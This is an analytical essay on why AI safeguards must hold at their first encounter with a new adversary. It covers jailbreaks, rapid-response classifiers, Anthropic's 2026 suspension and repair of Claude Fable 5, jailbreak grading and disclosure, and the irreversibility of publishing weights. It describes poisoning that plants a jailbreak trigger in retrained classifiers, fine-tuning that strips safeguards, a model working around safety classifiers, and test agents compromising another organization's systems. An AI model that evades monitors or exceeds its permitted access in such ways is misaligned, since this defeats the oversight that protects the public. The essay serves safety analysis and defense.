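# AI safeguards that must work the first time they meet a new adversary

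## What it means for a safeguard to work the first time

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards, which are measures meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting serious harm. A safeguard's adversary is any person or AI system that searches for a way past it. Engineers improve most safeguards the way they improved bridges and aircraft, by watching them fail and correcting the fault. But a safeguard in real use eventually meets an adversary or a method that its designers had not seen. This is a first encounter, and engineers can apply what they learn from it only to later encounters.

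Fixing a safeguard after it fails is often good enough, because the failure does little damage and the repair improves the system. It is not good enough when the first failure would do so much harm, or such lasting harm, that nobody would accept it as a way to learn.

### The repair loop

Ordinarily, engineers find the cause of a failure, fix it, and put the system back into use until the next failure. Early aircraft designers worked this way, and the method became known as "fly-fix-fly". According to *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, it worked best with low, slow aircraft. It did not suit nuclear weapons or space travel, where the consequences of an accident were too great and the system had to be "first-time safe".

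Public policy often works by trial and error. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power and three other hazards, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) describe five steps: set a policy, observe its effects, correct what went wrong, observe again, and correct again. They had expected this to fail for pesticides but found that it worked rather well, because long delays slowed the learning without stopping it. In their account, trial and error requires errors mild enough to bear and intelligible feedback that comes fairly promptly. For a safeguard on an AI model, it helps to divide these conditions more finely and add another, making four: the failure is visible, its harm is bounded, the means of repair still works afterwards, and the fix arrives before too much harm is done.

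All four held in a recent case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new safeguard against the technique and restored access on July 1. The researchers had reported the weakness they found. The harm was small because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still controlled access to the model, so it could withdraw it and change its safeguards, and three weeks was soon enough to do so. The company says the new safeguard works in over 99% of cases,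 but that figure covers only the reported technique.

Each condition can fail separately. Morone and Woodhouse note that persuasive evidence of DDT's damage took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and for most of that time there was no recognized error to correct. Someone who gets dangerous help from an AI model has good reason to hide it, so a failed safeguard can look the same as a working one.

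Nuclear power lacked the second condition. Even in the earliest days, its regulators never relied on normal trial and error, because a serious reactor accident would have been an unacceptable way to learn. They assumed that designers and operators would make mistakes, so they required wide safety margins, backup systems and containment to keep those mistakes from releasing radioactive material.

The third condition is easy to overlook until it no longer holds. On October 4, 2021, Facebook and its sister services were unreachable for six to seven hours after the company lost the network routes to the servers that tell other computers where to find it. Facebook ran those servers itself, and many of its engineers' tools depended on them, so the fault also disabled much of what the engineers would have used to fix it.

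A remedy can be too slow even when everyone can see the problem. Morone and Woodhouse cite a 1985 finding that most of the warming from greenhouse gases already in the air had probably not yet occurred. A government that waits for clear warming before it cuts emissions will still get the rest of that warming.

There are still good reasons to keep the loop. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, argues that there is no learning without error, and that a rule against trials without guarantees would forbid anything new. Guarding against every conceivable evil also uses up the resources a society needs when something inconceivable happens. Wildavsky, a political scientist, called the ability to respond after the fact "resilience" and wanted it balanced against anticipation. I find no reply to this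 argument where errors are many and small, but it has much less force where the first error destroys the ability to respond. Morone and Woodhouse propose a middle course of first building protections that make errors survivable, then learning from the errors.

### Safeguards on a present-day model

Developers now combine several kinds of safeguard on one model. Anthropic lists four for Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls. OpenAI describes much the same set in *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing a model with unusual hacking ability for release.

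Safety training, or refusal training, teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. It improves from one model to the next but still lets some requests through. On OpenAI's own set of cyberattack tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look clearly safe, which means blocking some that are probably harmless. This inconveniences ordinary users, and the classifier that repaired Fable 5 also interrupts more of their routine coding and debugging.

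Account monitoring covers more than a single exchange. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and can act against the account responsible, while OpenAI has its model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Access limits restrict who can use a capability. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's full cybersecurity abilities would at first be available only to a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure.

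Stacking imperfect layers helps to the extent that they miss different attacks. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand passes all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behavior, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because causing serious harm usually takes many steps, and a single universal jailbreak can help with all of them.

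How hard a jailbreak is to find depends on the threat model, a description of what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Research on image-recognition systems used to define this narrowly, for example by letting the adversary change each pixel by at most 8 parts in 255. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers working on language models almost always allow any input, and some let the adversary retrain the model. A claim that a safeguard "holds" means little unless we know which of these adversaries it held against.

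Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to break a safeguard in order to learn its weaknesses. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes working with most of the leading AI companies to find attacks, report them and help fix them. The team broke one model with a public attack in about ten minutes. Another model, released six months later, took over seven hours, but the team had still broken every model it had tried. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Red-teaming tests a safeguard before its first encounter with a real adversary, using the methods that the red team thought of. Those may include novel attacks, which fall outside the classes the builders prepared for, and adaptive attacks,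 which someone has tuned to that safeguard.

The usual score for a safeguard is its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked requests, that get past it. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut this rate from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but a persistent adversary can still get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 59% in twenty attempts and about 99% in a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures only illustrate why a low average rate does not ensure safety.

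An attack's reported success rate also depends on what the grader counts as a success. Rando and colleagues note that many automated graders count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame inconsistent criteria for unreliable success rates, and count an attack as successful only if the response addresses the malicious request and answers it completely. A difference between two published rates may therefore come from the graders rather than the safeguards.

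### Newness, finality and an opponent's choice

A first encounter can have three distinct properties: the attack is new, the failure is final, and an opponent chooses where to strike. Each can occur without the others, but people who worry about first encounters often treat them as one.

In the 1870s, bees started dying soon after farmers began to spray inorganic pesticides. Entomologists tested the beekeepers' complaint by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s, Morone and Woodhouse relate, experts were advising farmers to spray only after the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly did so. Nobody had foreseen the harm, but it could be repaired, and no one was trying to get around the remedy.

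A failure can be effectively irreversible even when the hazard is well understood and nobody intended harm. For example, an aquifer can take centuries to recover after a well-known poison seeps into it from a waste dump.

A test by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, illustrates the problem of an opponent's choice on its own. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. An attacker can choose the model that is cheapest to break, so strong defenses on one model don't prevent the attacker from getting help from a weaker one. But every weakness the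 testers found belonged to a known class with a known defense.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Wider testing reduces what is new, but it doesn't make a failure reversible. That requires containment or a way to withdraw the system. Average failure rates are also unreliable when an opponent chooses the inputs, because the opponent can hunt for a one-in-a-million flaw that would hardly matter if inputs arrived by chance. The line between chance and an opponent's choice is not perfectly sharp, since natural selection can also find a weakness without any planning. Houseflies in Sweden had become resistant to DDT by 1946, two years after its introduction.

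### The person and the model as adversary

The opponent of an AI safeguard is usually a person misusing a model, but it can also be the model itself. OpenAI treats these as two separate pathways to severe harm: "malicious actors using the model" and the model taking unauthorized actions with no malicious user involved. The second can occur during development, before any customer has access. OpenAI gives the example of AI agents that compromised another organization's systems while working on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic also found its Mythos 5.1 model working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

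A model is an adversary in this sense if it searches for a way past a safeguard, whether or not it bears anyone ill will. How useful each safeguard is depends on whether the adversary is a person or the model itself. A model with good refusal training is part of the defense against a human attacker. If the model is the adversary, that training is in doubt, and the defense depends more on safeguards outside the model, such as monitors that can stop its actions and limits on what it can reach. Banning an account is useful against a person but does nothing about a tendency that every copy of the model shares.

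Developers may not be able to fix a safeguard in time, or at all, after it fails. When someone finds a new attack on a safeguard already in service, the developer can often patch it, but the attack may do harm before the patch is ready. Some deployment decisions, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, cannot be undone if someone finds a fault later. Some writers also argue that developers get only one critical try at aligning a very powerful AI (making it reliably pursue what its makers intend), because failure would prevent any further attempt.

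## Repairing a safeguard after a new attack

When someone gets past a deployed safeguard, the developer has to repair it while other people may be using the same attack. Software companies have had this problem for decades, and AI developers have borrowed much of their practice. The adversary here is a person misusing a model that the developer still controls.

### Zero-day response in software

A zero-day is a weakness that attackers can exploit before the defender knows of it or has a fix. The response starts when somebody notices an attack or a researcher reports the flaw. The software's maker reproduces the fault, works out which versions have it, and may tell customers to switch off the affected feature while its engineers write and test a patch. Customers then have to install the patch, and some take months. Releasing the patch can increase the danger for customers who haven't installed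 it because, as Anthropic notes, attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying the patch.

The exposure window is the time from the first successful use of an attack until a working fix is in place. Much of it can pass before the company knows anything is wrong.

AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that hackers increasingly use it to do so. Anthropic's Mythos model can find unknown flaws even in open-source code that human experts have examined for decades, and can combine several of them into a working attack. When Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, it therefore gave the model first to 12 American technology and financial companies, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could patch their own software before hackers discovered the same flaws. Even after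 a maintainer learns of a flaw, however, attackers can exploit it until it is fixed.

### Rapid response for AI models

Unlike a software vendor, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can give every user a new classifier at once, without anyone having to install it. However, the repair is less exact. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty lines of code, but a jailbreak seldom has a single identifiable cause inside the model. The developer instead trains a classifier on examples of the attack, and must then test how well it recognizes versions it wasn't trained on.

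In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing only a few examples, block the whole class. They doubted that developers could build a defense that would withstand every attack. A decade of research and thousands of papers had brought little progress in protecting image-recognition systems, and people had publicly broken some of the best new defenses for language models within hours of their release.

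The method begins when the developer observes one successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognize a harmful answer after it has reached the user, but not in time to stop it. A language model then summarizes the strategy behind the attack and writes new attacks in the same style, each aimed at a different harmful request. The researchers call this step proliferation, and they generated up to 1,000 variants for each strategy. Finally, the developer retrains the classifier that screens users' inputs on the original attack, the variants and harmless requests. Without the harmless requests, the classifier could learn to stop the attack by blocking nearly everything.

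To measure how well this works, the team built a benchmark from six published jailbreak strategies. They applied each strategy to 100 harmful requests to produce training examples, and to 100 others to produce a test. For a harder test, they altered each strategy, as an attacker might after meeting a new defense, and used another 100 requests. They applied the defenses to three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and counted how often each defense refused harmless requests from real conversations with ChatGPT.

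The study compared five defenses. The most successful was retraining the input classifier, as described above. Another used a language model to write text-matching rules for filtering out attacks. A third trained a much simpler statistical classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. A fourth kept the existing classifier unchanged but gave it the five most similar known attacks alongside each new request. The last added protective wording to the user's prompt before it reached the model.

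After one example of each attack strategy, retraining the classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on familiar variants and more than 15-fold on altered ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The text-matching rules also did well on familiar variants but lost much more of their effect on altered attacks. Much of the benefit of retraining came from the generated variants. The retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks across both tests without them and about 1.3% with the full number. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less, and not consistently.

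The 15-fold figure is the better guide to results against a real adversary, but it is probably still too high. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody in the experiment studied the retrained classifier and adjusted an attack until it passed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries who learn of the method may design attacks around it.

That possibility matters more now that companies use the method. According to *Rapid Poison*, a 2026 paper, it is part of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which the company introduced for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The same paper describes how an adversary who can get corrupted examples into the generated training data can make the retrained classifier block harmless requests that share a chosen feature, such as a subject or keyword. More seriously, the adversary can plant a hidden trigger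 that makes the classifier let jailbreaks through, even kinds it was explicitly trained to stop. Corrupting 1% of the data was enough to reverse nearly all the decisions the adversary targeted.

A developer can test each retrained classifier before deploying it, but ordinary tests are unlikely to include a trigger that only the adversary knows. More thorough checks take time, and attackers can keep using the original jailbreak until the checks are finished.

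### What a week of exposure costs

Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds 20 times a day, and the developer takes 7 days to notice it and deploy a fix. The jailbreak then succeeds 140 times before it is fixed. If each success has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe before the fix is 1 − 0.999^140, or about 13%.

The numbers are invented, but changing them shows where a developer's effort would lower the risk most. If five of the seven days pass before anyone notices the attack, halving the two days of repair work lowers the risk only from 13% to 11%. Halving the detection time instead lowers it to about 9%. Faster retraining, which Peng and colleagues measured, shortens only the days after detection.

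Each new attack also leaves the system exposed until the developer repairs the safeguard. A developer that meets ten such attacks in a year, and takes a week to handle each one, has about a 75% chance of at least one catastrophe. Even a good fix leaves some risk from the old attack. If it blocks 99% of the attempts that used to succeed and people keep trying at the same rate, one attempt still gets through every five days. That is 73 successes a year, which carry a further risk of catastrophe of about 7%.

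A steady 20 a day is also a simplification, because an attack may start with one person who tells nobody and then spread quickly once somebody posts it online. A developer that notices the attack only after it has spread will have missed the period when a fix would have prevented the most harm.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented repair so far is Anthropic's June 2026 repair to Claude Fable 5. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's safeguards. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was released only to members of Project Glasswing.

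According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company's own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. But when Anthropic launched the model on June 9, it acknowledged that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thought that ruling out such jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that its staff could look for new attacks.

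Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass that produced a list of software vulnerabilities and one working demonstration of an exploit. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on an unrelated call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

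Accounts of June 12 conflict. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that senior officials saw export controls as a last resort after hours of talks. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of the company's models, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already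 in wide public use.

Officials feared that the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities, and that if Amazon could find it, so could a foreign adversary. One told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of dismissing the report as an isolated problem instead of fixing the flaw or pausing access. Another reason may have been a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, for which Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed source. Anthropic responded that the White House had never raised this with the company.

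Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. Its later tests supported the comparison, since every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce even the exploit demonstration.

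The company that ran those tests had a great deal at stake, but some outsiders agreed with its findings. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's first program for rewarding people who report flaws, read the Amazon research at Anthropic's invitation. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports her conclusion that the researchers had obtained only the help defenders need every day to find a bug, fix it and test the fix. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

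Anthropic therefore has the stronger argument about the severity of this bypass. But part of the government's worry was that a few days of public use had turned up a bypass that weeks of testing had not prevented, and officials had little time to judge whether worse would follow. The earlier testing could not settle that question, because its main result concerned universal jailbreaks and Amazon's technique was not one.

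Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique while its engineers and officials reviewed the evidence. On June 26 the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department had given permission to restore both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The department's AI testing center had examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

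The suspension ended the public's exposure to the bypass on the night of June 12, more than two weeks before the classifier was introduced, but it also took the model away from every user. A software vendor makes a similar tradeoff when it tells customers to switch off a faulty feature, though they usually lose much less.

After the model came back, the new classifier blocked more harmless requests. Moussouris complained in July of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and pointed out that the bugs remain in the software whether or not a model helps find them.

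Anthropic loosened its safeguards over the summer. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. In September, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it promises users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because people may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though still not to write exploits for them. Within three months, Anthropic had permitted most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. This fits Anthropic's view that the bypass exposed little of importance, but it also means that the emergency fix had blocked work that the company soon judged acceptable.

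### Grading a jailbreak

Much of the argument in June was about how serious the bypass was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure its severity. The same problem arose when a researcher separately claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim. In its view, some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that anyone could look up.

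After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

A grader scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

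- *Capability gain:* how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- *Breadth:* for how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- *Ease of weaponization:* how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- *Discoverability:* how easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and rates the finding CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. The grader may raise this level but not lower it, for instance if no fix is likely soon or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous.

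Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects it. Amazon's bypass would probably score zero as well, based on Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could match it.

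Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers already have is a sensible way to decide which report to deal with first, since blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The score is less suitable for judging how much danger the public is in. If several companies release models with the same dangerous ability and poor safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them will score low because attackers can already use the others, even though the overall danger has grown.

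Anthropic says it will begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is creating a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that somebody is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. In that case, even a fast response could only limit the damage.

### How outsiders should report a jailbreak

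A developer can repair only the weaknesses it knows about, and outsiders find many of them. Amazon could simply tell Anthropic, but most people who find a jailbreak have no such connection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many of these people have no safe way to report what they find. Both writers look for jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from better treatment of people who do this work, but they also describe their own experience. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly censored evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

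OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The companies choose the participants, require them to sign nondisclosure agreements, and grade their findings by criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not have a clear right to warn the other companies.

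Some secrecy is justified, because criminals can use a jailbreak that a researcher publishes before the developer has fixed it. Software companies and researchers settled a similar dispute with temporary embargoes, in which the researcher waits a few months before publishing but can still warn others who are affected. Since 1988, a coordination center called CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, arranged fixes among the affected companies, and then published advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar, independent clearinghouse for AI that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer at once, and publish figures on how long repairs take. Until it exists, they ask developers to limit their nondisclosure agreements and publish their grading criteria.

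Google argues that disclosure programs don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It prefers that users report bad answers from within its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found. Their reply is fair for attacks that a classifier can learn to recognize, but others may still take much longer to fix, and Anthropic's draft scale allows for such cases. Even a slow repair has to start with a description of the attack, though, and users can't give one through Google's feedback buttons.

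Since the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic has opened a more permissive channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anthropic doesn't pay for findings, but anyone can submit one without a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. However, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned that the shutdown could make AI developers less open with officials about their models.

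### When patching is enough

A repair loop works if the failure is visible, its harm is bounded, the means of repair survives, and the fix arrives in time. Whether a developer notices a jailbreak depends heavily on who finds it. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to work best if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use similar techniques to those who don't. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as a swear word, before they try it on something dangerous. A careful criminal would use different techniques and skip the trivial test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and those members can't be expected to report the jailbreaks they find. Keeping records of use helps to find such people, but customers dislike it. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it let eligible businesses use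 the model with no data retention until it had finished a new system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud infrastructure.

Whether patching a safeguard limits the harm depends mostly on what the adversary wants from the model. Someone who needs its help through a long series of steps may lose that help partway, when the developer patches the safeguard. But if one answer is enough to do serious damage, the patch comes too late to stop anyone who already has it. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases.

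A developer's ability to repair a safeguard is fairly secure as long as it runs the model on its own servers, but it loses that ability once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy. Even on its own servers, a developer can damage its ability to make repairs by attempting one. A poisoned update could make a classifier worse, much as a faulty command meant to fix a battery problem cut off contact with the Viking 1 lander on Mars.

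How quickly a developer must fix a safeguard depends on how much harm each successful use of the attack can do. For a jailbreak that produces rude jokes, a month may be fine. In the example with 20 successes a day and one catastrophe per 1,000 successes, keeping the risk from a single attack below 1% would allow only ten successes, so the developer would have half a day to fix the safeguard. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to train a new classifier for Fable 5 and get the government's permission to bring the model back. A developer working at that speed can meet a half-day limit only if it learns of the attack within that time and switches the model off while it prepares the fix.

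## Deployment decisions that cannot be undone

Anthropic could recall Claude Fable 5 in a single evening because its customers used the model over the internet and never held a copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to recall it. Many other decisions fall in between, and a developer can reverse them only partly, slowly, or at great expense.

Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on how much of a release the developer can withdraw, how quickly, what losses the withdrawal causes, and what remains outside the developer's control afterwards.

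A hosted model is the easiest to withdraw. The developer can cut off every user within hours, though doing so loses revenue and angers customers. But users keep the answers they already have, and anyone who has trained an imitation model on those answers keeps that model.

Published weights are at the other extreme. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can roll back all the existing copies of a model once the public can download it. The developer can remove the download page and release a corrected version, but an adversary will keep the old one. Publication also removes every safeguard that works from outside the model. Someone who runs a copy on a private computer can leave out the classifiers, and the developer has no account to monitor or ban.

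Stealing a hosted model's weights has the same effect on safeguards as releasing them openly, and the developer can no longer recall the model. Fewer people hold a stolen copy, and a thief may prefer not to share it, which could limit the harm. However, a thief who can break into a leading AI company is probably more capable than most people who download a model. The developer also may not know about the theft, and the public gets none of the benefits of an open release.

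A developer can switch off a hosted model quickly, but doing so becomes more disruptive as other services come to depend on it. If hospitals and banks have spent two years building their systems around a model, withdrawing it could do more harm than leaving a moderate fault in place. This dependence builds up one customer at a time, so a deployment can become irreversible without anyone deciding that it should. Customers can limit their dependence by keeping an older model or a manual procedure ready as a substitute.

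### The value of keeping a choice open

In the 1970s, economists studying the development of wild land worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that preserving the land has extra value if its owner may later learn more about what it is worth. The OECD credits Claude Henry with introducing the same idea that year, and defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

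Suppose a government would earn 6 from developing a valley, and the valley is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 if left wild. If the government must decide today, it will develop the valley, because 6 is more than the average of 5 from preserving it. If it can wait until it knows what the wild valley is worth, it will preserve the valley if the answer is 10 and develop it if the answer is 0, for an average of 8. The quasi-option value is 2, the difference between 8 and 6.

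If D is the later benefit of developed land and P is the later benefit of preserved land, a government that decides today gets the larger of the two averages, max(E[D], E[P]). A government that waits gets the average of the larger benefit, E[max(D, P)], which is never smaller. Waiting has this value even for a government that is indifferent to risk, because it can still develop land it preserved but can't restore land it developed.

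A developer faces the same asymmetry with a new model, because it can host the model now and publish the weights later, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published. Suppose publishing the weights is worth 10 and hosting the model is worth 7, since fewer people can use and study a hosted model. If a serious bypass of the safeguards is found later, the harm is 100 with the weights public and 20 with a hosted model that the developer can withdraw. If the chance of such a bypass is *p*, the expected value is 10 − 100*p* for publishing and 7 − 20*p* for hosting.

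| Chance of a serious bypass | Value of publishing | Value of hosting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 6.8 |
| 3.75% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 5% | 5 | 6 |
| 10% | 0 | 5 |

Publishing is better below 3.75%, and hosting is better above it. At 5%, publishing would still have a positive expected value and pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but hosting would be the better choice for the developer.

These figures are for a choice that is final either way, so they leave out the value of being able to publish later. To include it, suppose the benefits arrive evenly over two years, and the first year of hosting reveals whether a serious bypass exists. The developer hosts for a year, then publishes only if nobody has found one. Without a bypass, it gets 3.5 in the first year and 5 in the second, for a total of 8.5. With a bypass, it keeps hosting and gets 7 − 20 = −13. At a 10% chance of a bypass, this plan is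 worth 6.35, compared with 5 for hosting throughout, and the difference of 1.35 is the quasi-option value. Immediate publication is now the best choice only if the chance of a bypass is below about 1.9%.

The main weakness of the example is that nobody knows *p*. One careful person might put the chance of a serious bypass at 1% and another at 6%, which would lead them to opposite decisions. The losses are also guesses. If the loss from a bypass of published weights were 50 instead of 100, publishing would be the better one-time choice for any *p* below 10%.

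The risk of theft weakens the case for hosting. If a thief has a 20% chance of getting the hosted weights, and a stolen copy does as much harm as a published one, the expected harm from a bypass under hosting rises from 20 to 36. This raises the one-time threshold from 3.75% to about 4.7%. The case for hosting is also weaker if similar models are already public.

The example also ignores that a developer may get much of the benefit of a release while strangers suffer most of the harm. A choice that is good for the company can therefore be bad for everyone else.

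Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives over time, whatever the owner does with the land. With AI models, the release itself often produces the information. A developer that hosts a model for a year learns how people attack a hosted model, but learns little about attacks that require the weights. It can learn about those before releasing the weights only by giving them to red-teamers and letting them retrain the model.

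Some decisions also allow a middle option. In a later paper, *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) finds that some of the standard conclusions need modifying when the owner can develop part of the land. An AI developer can likewise publish a smaller model, or wait until defenders have prepared. The theory stops applying only when the developer could lose the ability to choose again, in the extreme case by losing control of the AI itself.

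### Safeguards meant to survive publication

If a safeguard still worked after the model's weights were published, the loss of 100 in the example would be smaller. The adversary here has the weights and can retrain the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a relatively small amount of new text.

Developers have mostly tried to resist this with more training. One such defense, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal activity that dangerous subjects produce in the model and is meant to leave the rest alone. A variant also attacks the model's internal activity during training, so that the model learns to withstand such interference. Adversaries have undone existing defenses of this kind within several hundred fine-tuning steps (each a small adjustment of the weights), and often far fewer. This is probably because safety training usually adds a thin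 layer of behavior on top of abilities that remain intact, so a little more training brings those abilities back.

Customers can also remove a hosted model's safeguards if the developer lets them fine-tune it. In February 2025, FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* showed that fine-tuning could do this to an open model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the last three companies could screen the training data or withdraw the fine-tuning service.

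O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous knowledge by filtering its training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). A program first searched every document for terms that another language model had drawn from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. Roughly 92% of documents in the main training set had fewer than two such terms and stayed in. The search flagged the rest, and a small classifier then read them and restored those it judged harmless. This two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation used in training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document.

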